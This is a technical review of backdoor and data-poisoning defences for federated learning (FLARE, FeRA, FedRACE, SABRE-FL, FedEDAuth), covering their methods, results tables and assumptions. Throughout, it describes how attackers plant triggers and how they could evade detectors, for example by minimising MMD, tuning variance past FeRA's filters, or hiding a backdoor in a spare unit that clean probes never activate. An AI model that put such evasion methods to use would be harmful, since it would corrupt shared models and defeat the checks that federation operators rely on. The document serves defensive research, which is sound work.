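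Krum did worse than plain averaging in five of the six cases. It adopts a single client's update, so an attacker who passes as normal controls the whole update for that round. FLARE's attack success rates of zero are a strong result, but they probably come from few test inputs. Almost every rate in the table is a multiple of one sixtieth, which suggests that each of the three runs used about 20 inputs. With zero successes in 60 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%.

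Without an attack, FLARE lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69.58% to 67.00%. The drop was 0.6 points on Kather and 0.2 on Fashion-MNIST. Wang and colleagues attribute FLARE's lower accuracy under attack to its discarding the useful knowledge that malicious updates also contain. That cannot explain a drop when every client is honest, and the uneven softmax weights are a likelier cause.

FLARE also did well against attempts to ruin the model altogether when three of the ten clients were malicious. Under an attack designed to defeat the trimmed mean, plain averaging reached 18.0% accuracy on Kather and FLARE reached 77.5%.

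Its protection weakened when attackers made up about 30% of the federation, well below the half that the counting argument allows. Wang and colleagues attribute this to client sampling. An honest majority in the whole federation does not guarantee one among the clients sampled in each round. They describe a federation of 50 clients, 15 of them malicious, from which the server draws ten per round. Attackers would then outnumber honest clients in about 3% of rounds, and at least once in nearly half of all 20-round runs.

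The test on unevenly split data was mild, since every client still had images from at least eight of the ten clothing classes. Attack success rates against FLARE rose to 1.6% and 5.0%, while those against the four other rules tested ranged from 13.3% to 100%.

Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the defence and trained its model to keep its penultimate vectors close to honest ones. The attack never succeeded, even in the two rounds out of 20 when the server gave the attacker at least average trust. However, this attacker matched only the average vector for each class, whereas the server uses MMD to compare whole sets of vectors. A stronger attacker would try to minimise the MMD directly.

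The server's work grows with the number of pairs of clients, which rises from 45 with ten clients to 1,225 with 50. Running time on Fashion-MNIST rose from 3.2 to 28.3 seconds per round.

### Comparing the relations between images

FLARE's MMD ignores which image produced which vector, even though every model receives the same images. It also requires the models' vectors to share a coordinate system. Later designs compare models differently. PenTiDef (2026) applies an autoencoder to the penultimate vectors. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) compares how each model relates the images to one another.

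The server runs each model on 100 clean test images per class, or 1,000 for a ten-class task, and records its output vectors rather than its penultimate-layer vectors. It then computes the cosine distance between the outputs for every pair of images, which gives a table called a representational dissimilarity matrix. The server compares two clients by their Pearson distance, which is one minus the correlation between the entries of their matrices.

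Suppose the server has two pictures of cats and one of an aeroplane. The table lists the distances between them under three clients' models.

| Client | Cat 1 to cat 2 | Cat 1 to aeroplane | Cat 2 to aeroplane | Pearson distance from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.57 |

B's distances are all 0.1 larger than A's, so the two sets correlate perfectly. C's model places the second cat closer to the aeroplane than to the first cat, and the Pearson distance reflects this. Rotating a model's output vectors would not change its distance matrix, so two models can be compared even if their coordinates don't match.

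To find outliers, the server computes each client's local outlier factor, which compares the density of clients around it with the density around its neighbours. If a client is on average 0.3 from its nearest neighbours and they are on average 0.1 from theirs, its factor is about 3. Clients inside an evenly spaced cluster score about 1. The server removes clients with scores above 1.5 and recalculates, because attackers close to one another can lower each other's scores. It can also lower the threshold if the remaining clients are still unusually far apart. It estimates the usual distance from early rounds, which it assumes are free of attacks, much as GShield does.

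Zhang, Xue and colleagues prove that honest clients in a dense cluster have factors between $1/(1+\epsilon)$ and $1+\epsilon$, where $1+\epsilon$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest reachability distance in the cluster. Reachability distance is a smoothed measure of how far apart clients are. If the largest distance is twice the smallest, the bound allows an honest client to have a factor as high as 2, which is above the threshold. The guarantee therefore helps only if honest clients form a tight cluster, and uneven data can prevent that.

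The experiments used ten clients, up to four of them malicious, on three image tasks and two text tasks. With evenly split data, the method missed no attackers and wrongly flagged 1.4% of honest clients. With moderately uneven data, it missed 0.6% of attackers and wrongly flagged 1.6% of honest clients. When 40% of clients attacked in every round, it kept the attack success rate below 5% on all five tasks.

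Zhang, Xue and colleagues also retested Li and colleagues' autoencoder, which examines updates. It wrongly flagged about a quarter of honest clients, and its F1 scores on uneven data ranged from 0.24 to 0.78, far below those Li and colleagues reported. This supports the concern that a threshold set at the mean error does more harm in a small federation. The two methods were closer with 20 clients on one of the text tasks, where the attack success rate was 1.8–4.2% with the matrices and 2.2–7.1% with the autoencoder.

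Zhang, Xue and colleagues argue that adaptive attackers would fail, but they do not test this experimentally. They reason that an attacker who wants to resemble honest clients must poison fewer examples or control fewer clients, which would make its backdoor too weak to matter. This argument assumes that a strong backdoor always changes a model's outputs on clean images.

### Clients whose representations vary too little

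FLARE and the dissimilarity matrices both identify attacks by their distance from honest clients. But Obioma, Sun and Mustafa (2025) found attacks in *Defending the Edge* where malicious clients changed the model's representations in ways that overlapped with honest clients' changes. The malicious clients stood out because their changes varied less from image to image. On CIFAR-10, the variance along the five main directions of change averaged 68% lower than for honest clients.

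Their defence, FeRA, relies on this difference. The server runs the shared model and each client's model on 64 "root" images and records the penultimate vectors in matrices $H_{\text{global}}$ and $H_i$. The difference $\Delta_i = H_i - H_{\text{global}}$ shows how client $i$'s training moved each image's vector. The server then computes six measures for each client:

- the largest eigenvalue of the covariance of $\Delta_i$, which is the variance of the movements along their main direction
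- the Frobenius norm of $\Delta_i$, which is the overall size of the movements
- a combined score that gives these two measures weights of 0.6 and 0.4, after rescaling
- the cosine similarity between the client's parameters and the shared model's, rescaled to run from 0 to 1
- the client's highest cosine similarity with any other client's parameters
- the ratio of the client's largest eigenvalue to the median for that round

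A consistency filter flags a client that ranks in the lower half for both the combined score and similarity to the shared model, and in the top 40% for similarity to another client. If these three conditions were independent, the filter would flag about 10% of honest clients. A second filter flags clients whose eigenvalue ratio is far above the median. The server multiplies a flagged client's update by 0.1 instead of discarding it, which limits the harm to honest clients but leaves attackers some influence.

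Obioma and colleagues tested FeRA with 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and sampled ten clients per round. On evenly split CIFAR-10 data, six backdoor attacks had an average success rate of 2.2% against FeRA, compared with 11.0% against FLTrust, 15.1% against FLAME and 92.8% without a defence. FeRA's average clean accuracy was 87.4%, less than half a percentage point below the undefended model's.

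The FeRA tests also varied how unevenly the data was split, using a parameter $\alpha$ for which lower values mean more uneven shares. Over eight attacks, the average attack success rate against FeRA was 1.7% at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 7.6% at $\alpha = 0.1$, where the worst result was 18.7%. These tests are more demanding than those of FLARE or the dissimilarity matrices, and they show that protection weakens when honest clients differ a great deal.

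The Anticipate attack deliberately adds variance, which lets it evade the consistency filter. With that filter alone, the attack's success rate was 95.5%, about the same as with no defence. Adding the second filter lowered the rate to 1.8% because the attack had produced too much variance. An attacker would therefore aim for a level of variance that passes both filters.

Low variance is also ambiguous. If a client's training moves every vector half as far, the variance of the movements falls to a quarter, whatever data the client used. An honest client with few examples, or with examples that the shared model already classifies well, could therefore have a low combined score. The filter's other two conditions offer some protection against this error.

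### When the encoder is frozen

When clients share a frozen encoder, it produces the same vector for a given input in every client's model, so the server has to test the parts that clients train. *FedRACE* (Yan, Yang and Du, 2025) does this for models in which clients train a small network on top of a frozen encoder such as CLIP's.

The small network has a projection layer, which turns the encoder's embeddings into more compact vectors, and a head, which turns those vectors into class probabilities. The client alternates between training the head to classify correctly while the projection is fixed and training the projection with a triplet loss while the head is fixed. The triplet loss pulls vectors of the same class together and pushes vectors of different classes apart.

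The server then checks each head's predictions on shared representations of the classes. If client $i$'s head gives class $c$ a probability of $\hat{y}_i^c$, then $-2\log \hat{y}_i^c$ measures how badly the prediction fits. It is 0.21 for a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.1. Yan and colleagues combine these values over all classes into a score for each client, based on the statistical measure called deviance.

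To set a threshold, the server sorts the scores and considers every point at which it could split them into an honest and a malicious group. It estimates the mean of each group and the variance of the scores, then chooses the split with the lowest upper bound on the rate of misclassified clients. It repeats this on random subsets and removes clients that it flags in more than half of the trials. Yan and colleagues report clean accuracy of 76–77% on CIFAR-100 and 56–57% on Food-101, a set of food photographs, with the lowest attack success rates among the defences they compared. Two of the other defences had attack success rates of up to 40%.

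A similar test might work for federated prompt learning, the setting of SABRE-FL. The server could check how well the text embeddings from each submitted prompt classify typical image embeddings from each class. A prompt that fails only on triggered images would still pass.

### Probe images that carry no trigger

The server does not know an attacker's trigger, so it can only probe models with clean inputs. A backdoored model may still respond to these inputs differently from a model without a backdoor. Training on mislabelled images can disturb the features that the model uses for correctly labelled ones, and the attacker may also train longer or scale up its update to make the backdoor last.

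These causes are hard to separate in the existing experiments. In Zhang, Xue and colleagues' image tests, honest clients trained for five passes over their data and attackers for ten, so the dissimilarity matrices may reflect the extra training as well as the backdoor. An honest client that trained for ten passes would have been a useful control. In the text tests, every client trained for one pass and detection was almost perfect, but the text backdoor caused more noticeable errors on clean inputs, which made it easier to find.

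The choice of probe images may matter too. Wang and colleagues report results for different numbers of probe images but not for different classes. One of their tests suggests that the probes don't have to show the class under attack. In it, three of ten clients trained an object detector to label marked civilian cars as military ones, while the server's probes were five pictures of tanks. The unprotected model mislabelled all four example cars shown, and the model with FLARE labelled all four correctly, but four pictures are too few to establish an attack success rate.

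Clean probes cannot reveal every backdoor. Many networks contain units that output $\max(0, v)$, where $v$ is a weighted sum of their inputs. If one of these units is spare, an attacker may be able to set its weights so that $v$ is positive only when the trigger is present, then connect the unit to the target class. The unit outputs zero for every clean image, so the backdoor does not change the model's penultimate vectors or outputs on the probes. FLARE, the dissimilarity matrices and FeRA's measures of variance would all fail to detect it.

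Averaging makes this attack harder because the server mixes the unit's weights with those from other clients. The attacker may have to enlarge its changes to those weights or repeat them over many rounds. An enlarged change could show up in the update even though it has no effect on the probes, which is a reason to check both parameters and representations. FeRA checks both, but its filter for enlarged updates measures their effect on the root images, so it would miss a unit that stays at zero on all those images.

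## The case for inspecting embeddings of the clients' data

A client that plants a backdoor by poisoning its data has to put the trigger into its own training images. Clean probe images don't contain the trigger, but it may be detectable in embeddings of the client's own images. Each client computes these embeddings with a shared frozen encoder and sends them to the server without sending the images.

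Embeddings also let the server examine each of a client's examples separately. If a client poisons 20 of its 200 images, the other 180 dilute the effect on its update, but the server still receives a separate vector for each poisoned image. Because the encoder is frozen, an image's embedding does not depend on how long or how well the client trained, which removes one source of variation among honest clients. In principle, the approach also works with secure aggregation, because the server can use the embeddings to decide which clients to accept, then add up their updates without seeing any of them individually.

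The approach covers only attacks that pass through the data, so it does not replace checks on the updates.

### The attack that SABRE-FL addresses

Khan and colleagues presented SABRE-FL at ICLR 2026 as a defence for federated prompt learning with CLIP. In their threat model, the attacker controls a quarter of the clients by default. Each malicious client adds a noise pattern, too faint for a person to notice, to some of its training images and relabels them as the attacker's class. While training its prompt, the client also adjusts the pattern to move the images' embeddings towards the text embedding of that class. The attacker knows the CLIP model and the training procedure, but the threat model does not specify whether the attacker knows about the detector.

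Khan and colleagues argue that the attack gives itself away, because a change in the embedding large enough to fool the classifier should also be large enough to detect. A short calculation supports the first half of this argument. Let $z$ be the embedding of a clean image and $z^\star$ the embedding of the same image with the trigger. Let $t_y$ and $t_a$ be the text embeddings of the true class and the attacker's class, with all vectors scaled to length 1. The true class starts with a lead of $m = z\cdot(t_y - t_a)$ in cosine similarity. If the prompts are fixed, the trigger can overturn that lead only if

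$$\lVert z^\star - z\rVert > \frac{m}{\lVert t_a - t_y\rVert}$$

Suppose the lead is 0.05 and the two text embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.7, which puts them 0.77 apart. The trigger then has to move the image's embedding by more than 0.065. Poisoned prompts can reduce this minimum by moving the text embeddings so that the lead shrinks.

The second half of the argument is weaker. Two clean photographs with a cosine similarity of 0.8 are 0.63 apart, about ten times the minimum movement in this example. The size of the movement may therefore not stand out from the ordinary differences between images, and the server never has the clean version of a triggered image to compare it with. Detection therefore depends on the trigger moving embeddings in a recognisable direction.

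### How the server trains the detector

Before federated training starts, the server makes its own examples of poisoning. Khan and colleagues used Caltech-101, which has 9,146 pictures of everyday objects, as the auxiliary dataset. They added triggers to some of the pictures, ran clean and triggered pictures through CLIP's image encoder, and labelled each embedding 0 for clean or 1 for poisoned.

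They then trained a small neural network to tell the two kinds apart. It takes the 512 numbers of an embedding, passes them through a hidden layer of 128 units and outputs a score for each label. It has about 66,000 parameters. Training took 20 passes over the auxiliary embeddings, and the server does not retrain the detector during federated learning. Khan and colleagues report that the detector classified more than 90% of individual embeddings correctly on each of five other datasets.

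During federated training, a client sends its prompt and the embeddings of its training images, but not the images' labels. For a client with 100 images, the embeddings contain 51,200 numbers, 25 times as many as a prompt of 2,048 numbers. At four bytes per number, the embeddings take up about 200 kilobytes, which is small compared with the initial download of CLIP. An honest client whose images don't change would need to send its embeddings only once, because they stay the same from round to round.

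### From flagged images to rejected clients

The server scores client $k$ by the share of its $n_k$ embeddings that the detector flags:

$$S_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{j=1}^{n_k} D(z_j^k)$$

Here $D$ is 1 for an embedding that the detector classifies as poisoned and 0 otherwise. Pooling the results over many images makes up for errors on single images. Suppose the detector is wrong about 10% of clean images and 10% of poisoned ones, and each client has 100 images. An honest client will have about 10 images flagged, and rarely more than 20. A client that poisons half of its images will have about 50 flagged. A client that poisons only five will have about 14 flagged, which is well within the range for honest clients.

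This calculation assumes the detector has the same error rate on every client's images. If it tends to flag satellite photographs by mistake, an honest client that has only such photographs could have most of them flagged.

In each round, the SABRE-FL server ranks the clients by $S_k$ and leaves the top $m$ out of the average, where $m$ is the assumed maximum number of malicious clients, instead of applying a fixed threshold. It discards the whole prompt from each of these clients, whereas FeRA keeps a tenth of a suspect update and FedSurrogate repairs the suspect layers. The server then sends the new shared prompt to all clients, including those it excluded.

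Ranking means no threshold has to be chosen for each new task, but the defence then depends on a good estimate of $m$. Some attackers remain in the average if $m$ is too low, and the server excludes honest clients if it is too high. The server may exclude the same honest clients each time, because their embeddings do not change between rounds. The shared prompt would then never learn from their images.

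Khan and colleagues also describe the ranking in two ways, by the number of flagged embeddings and by the share. The two rankings are the same when all clients submit the same number of embeddings, but they can differ otherwise. An honest client with 600 images and a 10% error rate has about 60 flagged, while a malicious client with 100 images, half of them poisoned, has about 50. Ranking by number would remove the honest client first, even though the malicious client has a larger share of flagged embeddings.

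### The lemma and its assumptions

The abstract of Khan and colleagues' paper claims theoretical as well as experimental support for the detector. The theory consists of a lemma, which the paper states without a proof. Its first assumption is that every triggered embedding lies more than some margin $\epsilon$ from the clean embedding of the same image:

$$\lVert z - z^\star \rVert_2 > \epsilon \quad \text{for some } \epsilon > 0$$

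The second assumption is that the detector makes almost no errors on its auxiliary training data. Under both assumptions, Khan and colleagues expect the detector to generalise well to unseen clients that use a noise trigger. Their reason is that the frozen encoder keeps the distribution of poisoned embeddings stable.

The assumptions are too weak to establish this. The margin separates each image from its own triggered copy, but a detector has to separate all clean images from all triggered ones. Suppose an embedding were a single number, clean images lay at 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the trigger raised each by 1. The triggered copy of the image at 2 would then lie at 3, where a detector couldn't distinguish it from the clean image at 3.

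Low training error rules out this kind of overlap in the auxiliary data, but not in the clients' data. The missing condition is easiest to see for a detector with a straight boundary, which flags an embedding when $a\cdot z > b$ for some direction $a$ and threshold $b$. It classifies a clean image and its triggered copy correctly only if

$$a\cdot(z^\star - z) > b - a\cdot z \ge 0$$

The right-hand inequality requires the client's clean images to fall on the clean side of a boundary that the server fitted to other images. The left-hand inequality requires the client's trigger to move an embedding far enough in direction $a$ to cross that boundary. SABRE-FL's network can learn a curved boundary, but it also needs both conditions to hold. Whether they do depends on the clients' images and triggers, so the case for SABRE-FL has to be based on experiments.

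### Results on five datasets

The main experiments used images of 102 flower species, 37 cat and dog breeds, 100 aircraft variants, 101 dishes and 47 kinds of texture. Clients trained prompts on eight images per class, and a quarter of the clients were malicious. Khan and colleagues do not give the number of clients in this test. In a follow-up experiment, the server removes two malicious clients, which would imply eight clients in total if the malicious share is the same.

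The table compares SABRE-FL with four defences that use only the prompts: trimmed mean, median, FLAME and norm bounding. Norm bounding shrinks any update longer than the median length. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in per cent.

| Dataset | No defence | Trimmed mean | Median | Norm bounding | FLAME | SABRE-FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 77.9 / 41.7 | 76.8 / 12.3 | 77.4 / 10.4 | 79.0 / 22.0 | 76.4 / 3.8 | 76.6 / 1.1 |
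| Pets | 94.2 / 16.3 | 93.7 / 5.6 | 94.1 / 5.3 | 92.6 / 22.5 | 93.4 / 7.8 | 94.5 / 4.4 |
| Textures | 65.6 / 34.8 | 63.7 / 31.0 | 65.9 / 28.1 | 67.6 / 37.5 | 66.0 / 8.7 | 64.9 / 6.8 |
| Aircraft | 32.8 / 93.9 | 32.4 / 83.1 | 32.1 / 79.4 | 30.9 / 86.2 | 31.5 / 16.4 | 32.1 / 7.6 |
| Food | 90.0 / 20.6 | 90.0 / 6.4 | 90.1 / 5.5 | 89.7 / 17.2 | 89.9 / 3.2 | 90.6 / 1.9 |

SABRE-FL has the lowest attack success rate on every dataset, averaging 4.4% compared with 41.5% for no defence. Its clean accuracy stays within 1.3 points of the undefended model's. SABRE-FL's advantage over the median and the trimmed mean is largest on the aircraft dataset, where attacks succeed about 80% of the time against both.

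SABRE-FL's advantage over FLAME is much smaller. FLAME averages 8.0% and needs only the clients' prompts. The two defences differ by less than four points on four of the five datasets. In this test, the 2,048 numbers in each prompt were therefore enough to provide most of SABRE-FL's protection, which fits the earlier point that attacks are harder to hide in small updates. An operator would have to decide whether the remaining improvement justifies collecting embeddings.

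The comparison on pets also says little about SABRE-FL, because the attack was weak there even without a defence.

### What happens when the filter makes mistakes

To see how much an imperfect filter would matter, Khan and colleagues deliberately left some malicious clients in the average.

| Attackers left in | Pets: clean accuracy | Pets: attack success | Textures: clean accuracy | Textures: attack success |
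|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% | 4.7% | 62.2% | 11.3% |
| 2 | 91.1% | 7.2% | 61.0% | 14.1% |
| 3 | 90.5% | 9.1% | 61.1% | 19.7% |
| 4 | 89.8% | 10.1% | 60.5% | 25.5% |

On textures, each additional attacker raised the success rate by about five points on average. The damage grows gradually, so catching most of the attackers is still worthwhile.

Removing honest clients along with the two malicious ones hardly changed clean accuracy. With two honest clients also removed, it was 94.9% on pets, 63.5% on textures and 90.3% on food. Wrongly excluding a client lowers accuracy only slightly when the remaining clients hold similar images. The loss would be larger if the excluded client were the only one with images of some class.

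In another test, malicious clients optimised their triggers for either one or five passes, compared with three in the main experiments. Without a defence, going from one pass to five raised the attack success rate from 61.7% to 87.6% on aircraft and from 3.0% to 22.6% on food. With SABRE-FL, the rate changed from 3.2% to 0% on aircraft and from 2.2% to 3.1% on food. The better-optimised triggers did not get past the filter, as one would expect if the shift in embeddings that makes the attack work also makes it detectable.

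More training images per class also helped the attacker. Khan and colleagues varied the number from 2 to 16. Without a defence, the attack success rate exceeded 85% on aircraft and food at 16 images per class. They report that SABRE-FL kept it below 5% for every number of images and every dataset. This contradicts their main results, where the rates with SABRE-FL at eight images per class were 6.8% on textures and 7.6% on aircraft.

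The aircraft results vary widely between experiments. With SABRE-FL, the attack success rate was 7.6% in the main test and 0% with stronger triggers. It was 0.4% when the server removed one honest client along with the two attackers, and 17.2% when it removed two honest clients along with them. Removing a second honest client should not restore the backdoor when the attackers' updates are already excluded, so chance probably accounts for much of the difference. The spread is wider than the nine-point gap between SABRE-FL and FLAME on aircraft, so repeated runs are needed to show which is better there.

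None of these variations explains the 89.6% attack success rate that SABRE-FL allowed on aircraft under the most uneven split of the data. The ranking may explain it, because if uneven data leave some honest clients with many wrongly flagged images, those clients can take the $m$ places on the exclusion list in place of attackers.

### FedEDAuth compares clients with trusted data

SABRE-FL's server needs examples of poisoned embeddings, so its operator has to anticipate the kind of trigger attackers will use. An alternative is to describe clean data and measure how far each client's data departs from that description. *FedEDAuth* (Lodge, Aklekar and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to counterfeit computer chips. Manufacturers, distributors and test laboratories want to train a shared model that recognises fakes from photographs, without showing their images to competitors. A malicious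 participant might poison its data so that the model accepts fake chips as authentic.

The design adds an authentication server, which an independent auditor runs. This server gives every client the same frozen vision transformer. Each client runs the model on its images and returns the embeddings with their labels. The authentication server then compares them with embeddings from a trusted set of reference images. To keep poisoned updates out of the average, only clients that pass may train the shared model and send updates to the central server.

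The clients train a ResNet-18, a convolutional network with no connection to the encoder, so inspecting embeddings does not require the federation to train on top of a frozen encoder, as prompt learning does. Using a separate encoder for detection also avoids relying on one network for both classification and detection. SABRE-FL uses CLIP for both, which is risky if an attacker can tamper with the shared frozen network, as *ShadowFPT* (2026) proposes.

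For each class $c$, the authentication server computes the mean $\mu_c$ of the reference embeddings and their covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$, which records how much the embeddings vary in each direction. It then scores each client with three measures.

**Outlier fraction.** The server measures how far an embedding $x$ lies from its class mean by its Mahalanobis distance $d(x)$, whose square is

$$d(x)^2 = (x-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1} (x-\mu_c)$$

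Suppose clean embeddings had two coordinates, with a mean of (0, 0) and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the mean by ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 4, because clean embeddings vary less in the second coordinate. The server counts $x$ as an outlier if its Mahalanobis distance exceeds a threshold $\tau_c$, for example the 99th percentile of the distances among the clean embeddings. The outlier fraction $F_i$ is the fraction of client $i$'s images that are outliers. With the 99th percentile as the threshold, $F_i$ should be about 1% for an honest client whose images match the reference set.

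**Mean shift.** The server computes the mean $\hat\mu_c^{(i)}$ of the client's embeddings in each class and averages the distance from the reference mean over the set of classes $\mathcal{C}$:

$$M_i = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}} \big\lVert \hat\mu_c^{(i)} - \mu_c \big\rVert$$

This measure can detect a change that affects many images but is too small to make any of them an outlier. If a trigger moves every poisoned image by the same vector and the client poisons half of the images in each class, each class mean moves by half that vector.

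**Micro-cluster score.** For each class, the server pools the client's embeddings with the reference embeddings and splits them into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering method. It treats a group as suspicious if the group consists mostly of the client's embeddings, is compact and lies far from the clean data. Images with the same trigger may form such a group. The score $C_i$ reflects how prominent these groups are, but Lodge and colleagues give no formula for it.

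A weighted sum combines the three measures:

$$S_i = w_F F_i^{\,p} + w_M M_i + w_C C_i$$

Lodge and colleagues gave the outlier fraction the largest weight but do not report the weights or the exponent $p$. With $p = 2$, an outlier fraction of 0.1 contributes 0.01 before weighting, a fraction of 0.5 contributes 0.25, and a fraction of 1 contributes 1. An exponent above 1 therefore reduces the scores of honest clients with a few odd images but also makes partly poisoned clients harder to detect.

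An earlier paper, *Identifying Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Anomaly Detection* (2022), applies Mahalanobis distance to client updates. The server subtracts the average parameter change from each client's change, cuts the result into fragments and scores the fragments by their Mahalanobis distance. The formula is the same, but the input is model parameters, so the server needs no embeddings from the clients.

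### How large a reference set the method needs

The Mahalanobis formula needs many reference images per class, although Lodge and colleagues suggest that the reference set need not be large because it only anchors the comparison. For embeddings of 512 numbers, the covariance matrix has no inverse unless it is computed from at least 513 images of the class. A server with fewer images has to simplify the matrix, for instance by ignoring correlations between coordinates.

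A reference set only slightly larger than the minimum also causes errors, because the matrix fits the reference images too closely and new clean images tend to lie farther from the mean than the reference images do. If the server sets its threshold at the 99th percentile of the reference images' distances, well over 1% of an honest client's images may exceed it. The server would avoid this error by setting the threshold on clean images that it did not use to compute the matrix.

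Small clients raise a similar problem for the mean shift. Even if a client's images come from the same distribution as the reference set, its class mean will differ from $\mu_c$ by chance. The expected squared distance is the total variance of the embeddings divided by the number of images the client has in that class. A client with 20 images in a class will typically show twice the shift of one with 80. The server should allow for this before it treats a shift as suspicious.

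### The test on counterfeit chips

Lodge and colleagues started with 6,387 photographs of chips. They turned 3,000 of these into simulated counterfeits by adding scratches, smudges, fading and other signs of wear. Five of the 50 clients were malicious and added faint scratch patterns to all their images, both authentic and counterfeit, to blur the difference between the two classes.

FedEDAuth gave the five malicious clients the five highest suspicion scores, with outlier fractions near 1. It flagged none of the 45 honest clients. Lodge and colleagues report the same result in every trial, but they leave a study of stability across random seeds to future work. After the server excluded the malicious clients, the shared model reached 94.17% accuracy, with 95.11% recall and 93.25% precision on the chips.

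The separation between honest and malicious clients is clear, but the attack was easy to detect. A client that scratches every image shifts its whole dataset, so all three measures should rise together. The malicious clients also had less data than average, making up 10% of the clients but holding only 4.46% of the training data. A small client's class means vary more by chance, which may have inflated the malicious clients' mean shifts, but this cannot explain outlier fractions near 1.

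The attack also did little measurable harm. Lodge and colleagues give the accuracy of the shared model under three aggregation rules without FedEDAuth.

| Aggregation rule | No attack | With attack | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 94.47% | 93.01% | 1.46 |
| Trimmed mean | 93.33% | 92.18% | 1.15 |
| Krum | 83.42% | 78.73% | 4.69 |

The test set contained about 958 images, so the accuracy FedAvg lost under attack corresponds to about 14 images. The model with FedEDAuth came within 0.3 points, or three images, of the FedAvg result without an attack. Differences this small could easily arise between two training runs. Because there was little accuracy to recover, the main evidence for FedEDAuth is its ranking of the clients.

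Overall accuracy may also be the wrong measure, because Lodge and colleagues describe the scratches as a trigger. They do not report how often the poisoned model accepted counterfeit chips with the scratch pattern, so the results do not show how well the filter protected against a backdoor.

In a second experiment, the malicious clients poisoned 90%, 70% or 50% of their images. FedEDAuth separated them from the honest clients at the two higher levels, but at 50%, one malicious client's score was among the honest clients' scores. Lodge and colleagues argue that averaging dilutes such light poisoning, so it has little effect on the shared model. This is plausible for overall accuracy, which fell by only 1.46 points when the malicious clients poisoned all their images. The argument is less reassuring for backdoors, where attackers usually poison only part of their data, as the malicious clients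 in SABRE-FL's experiments do.

Lodge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attackers who know about FedEDAuth and shape their triggers to produce normal embeddings. They also expect greater differences between honest clients to narrow the gap in scores. In their experiment, clients received random portions of one collection of photographs. A real distributor might photograph chips from a few manufacturers with its own camera and lighting, so its embeddings could form a compact group far from the reference set without any poisoning.

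Using scratches as the trigger adds to this worry, because scratches were also among the marks that defined a counterfeit chip. An honest firm with many worn but authentic chips could look much like an attacker.

### Learning what poison looks like or what clean data look like

SABRE-FL and FedEDAuth can classify the same image differently. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates. The first varies with the subject of the picture, and the noise trigger in the server's training examples raises the second. Clean reference embeddings centre on (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate. A detector trained to separate clean from poisoned examples flags any image whose second coordinate is above 2. A detector based only on clean data flags any image more than 3 units from the centre.

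| Image | Embedding | Learned boundary | Distance from clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, familiar subject | (1, 0) | Passes | Passes |
| Familiar subject with the noise trigger | (1, 4) | Flagged | Flagged |
| Familiar subject with a weaker version of the trigger | (1, 2.5) | Flagged | Passes |
| Familiar subject with a different trigger | (1, −4) | Passes | Flagged |
| Clean, unfamiliar subject | (6, 0) | Passes | Flagged |

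The learned boundary is more sensitive than the distance measure to the kind of poisoning in its training examples, and it can avoid flagging harmless differences in image subject. However, it can miss a trigger that moves embeddings in another direction. The distance measure requires no assumptions about the trigger, but it flags honest clients whose images differ from the reference set.

The two methods therefore need different data on the server. SABRE-FL can use pictures of everyday objects to protect a model for aircraft or food, provided the trigger's effect carries over. FedEDAuth needs trusted images from the same task, with enough examples of every class. Lodge and colleagues point out that certified laboratories already keep collections of authentic chips, but the server would also need examples of the second class, counterfeits. In medicine, the reference scans might have to cover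 every type of scanner in the federation.

The table simplifies SABRE-FL's position in one respect. A classifier learns to ignore only differences found in its training data, so one trained on Caltech-101 may not be prepared for subjects or image styles missing from that dataset.

### Scoring with and without labels

FedEDAuth compares each embedding with the clean data for the label that the client reports, whereas SABRE-FL receives no labels. This difference matters most for label flipping. Suppose authentic chips have embeddings around 0 and counterfeit ones around 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. If a client labels a counterfeit chip as authentic, the chip's embedding of 10 is normal for the whole dataset but ten standard deviations from the mean for authentic chips, so scoring by class would expose it. This is a prediction from the formulas, since Lodge and colleagues leave label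 flipping to future work.

Labels could also help against the attack on prompt learning, in which malicious clients relabel their triggered images. An image of one aircraft variant labelled as another may look out of place in its new class even if the trigger has no recognisable effect. However, the trigger moves the image's embedding towards the text embedding of the attacker's class, which may make the image look more normal under its false label.

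Scoring by class requires a separate mean and covariance for each class, so 100 variants of aircraft would require 100 sets of trusted images. It also reveals to the server what each client's data contain and in what proportions. Labels don't stop a client from submitting embeddings of clean images instead of embeddings of its own data, because it can send the correct labels with them.

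## Whether poison shows in embeddings when pixels and parameters hide it

An encoder computes an embedding from an image's pixels, so the embedding cannot contain any trace of poison that the pixels lack. But it can make a trace easier to find by discarding much of the variation among ordinary images. A faint trigger may be lost when the encoder reduces the image to 512 numbers. In federated prompt learning, there is a mathematical reason to expect the trigger to survive, because the model the attacker wants to fool uses the same 512 numbers.

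### Why a trigger has to move the embedding

When CLIP's encoders are frozen, the classifier receives only a picture's embedding $z$, which it compares with the text embedding of each class. A trigger that leaves $z$ unchanged therefore cannot change the prediction. During training, a picture affects the prompt only through its embedding and its label, so a client that added such a trigger and relabelled the picture would send the same update as if it had only changed the label. The prompt could not learn to treat pictures with the trigger differently from the same pictures without it.

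The minimum distance that a trigger has to move the embedding follows from the same decision rule. With $t_y$ and $t_a$ again standing for the text embeddings of the true class and the attacker's class, the true class's lead $m=z\cdot(t_y-t_a)$ has to become negative when the triggered picture's embedding $z^\star$ replaces $z$. This requires $(z-z^\star)\cdot(t_y-t_a)>m$. A dot product never exceeds the product of the two vectors' lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

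$$\lVert z^\star-z\rVert>\frac{m}{\lVert t_y-t_a\rVert}=\frac{m}{\sqrt{2-2\,t_y\cdot t_a}}$$

For a lead of 0.05, the minimum is 0.065 when the two text embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.7. It rises to 0.079, a turn of about 4.5 degrees, when the similarity is 0.8.

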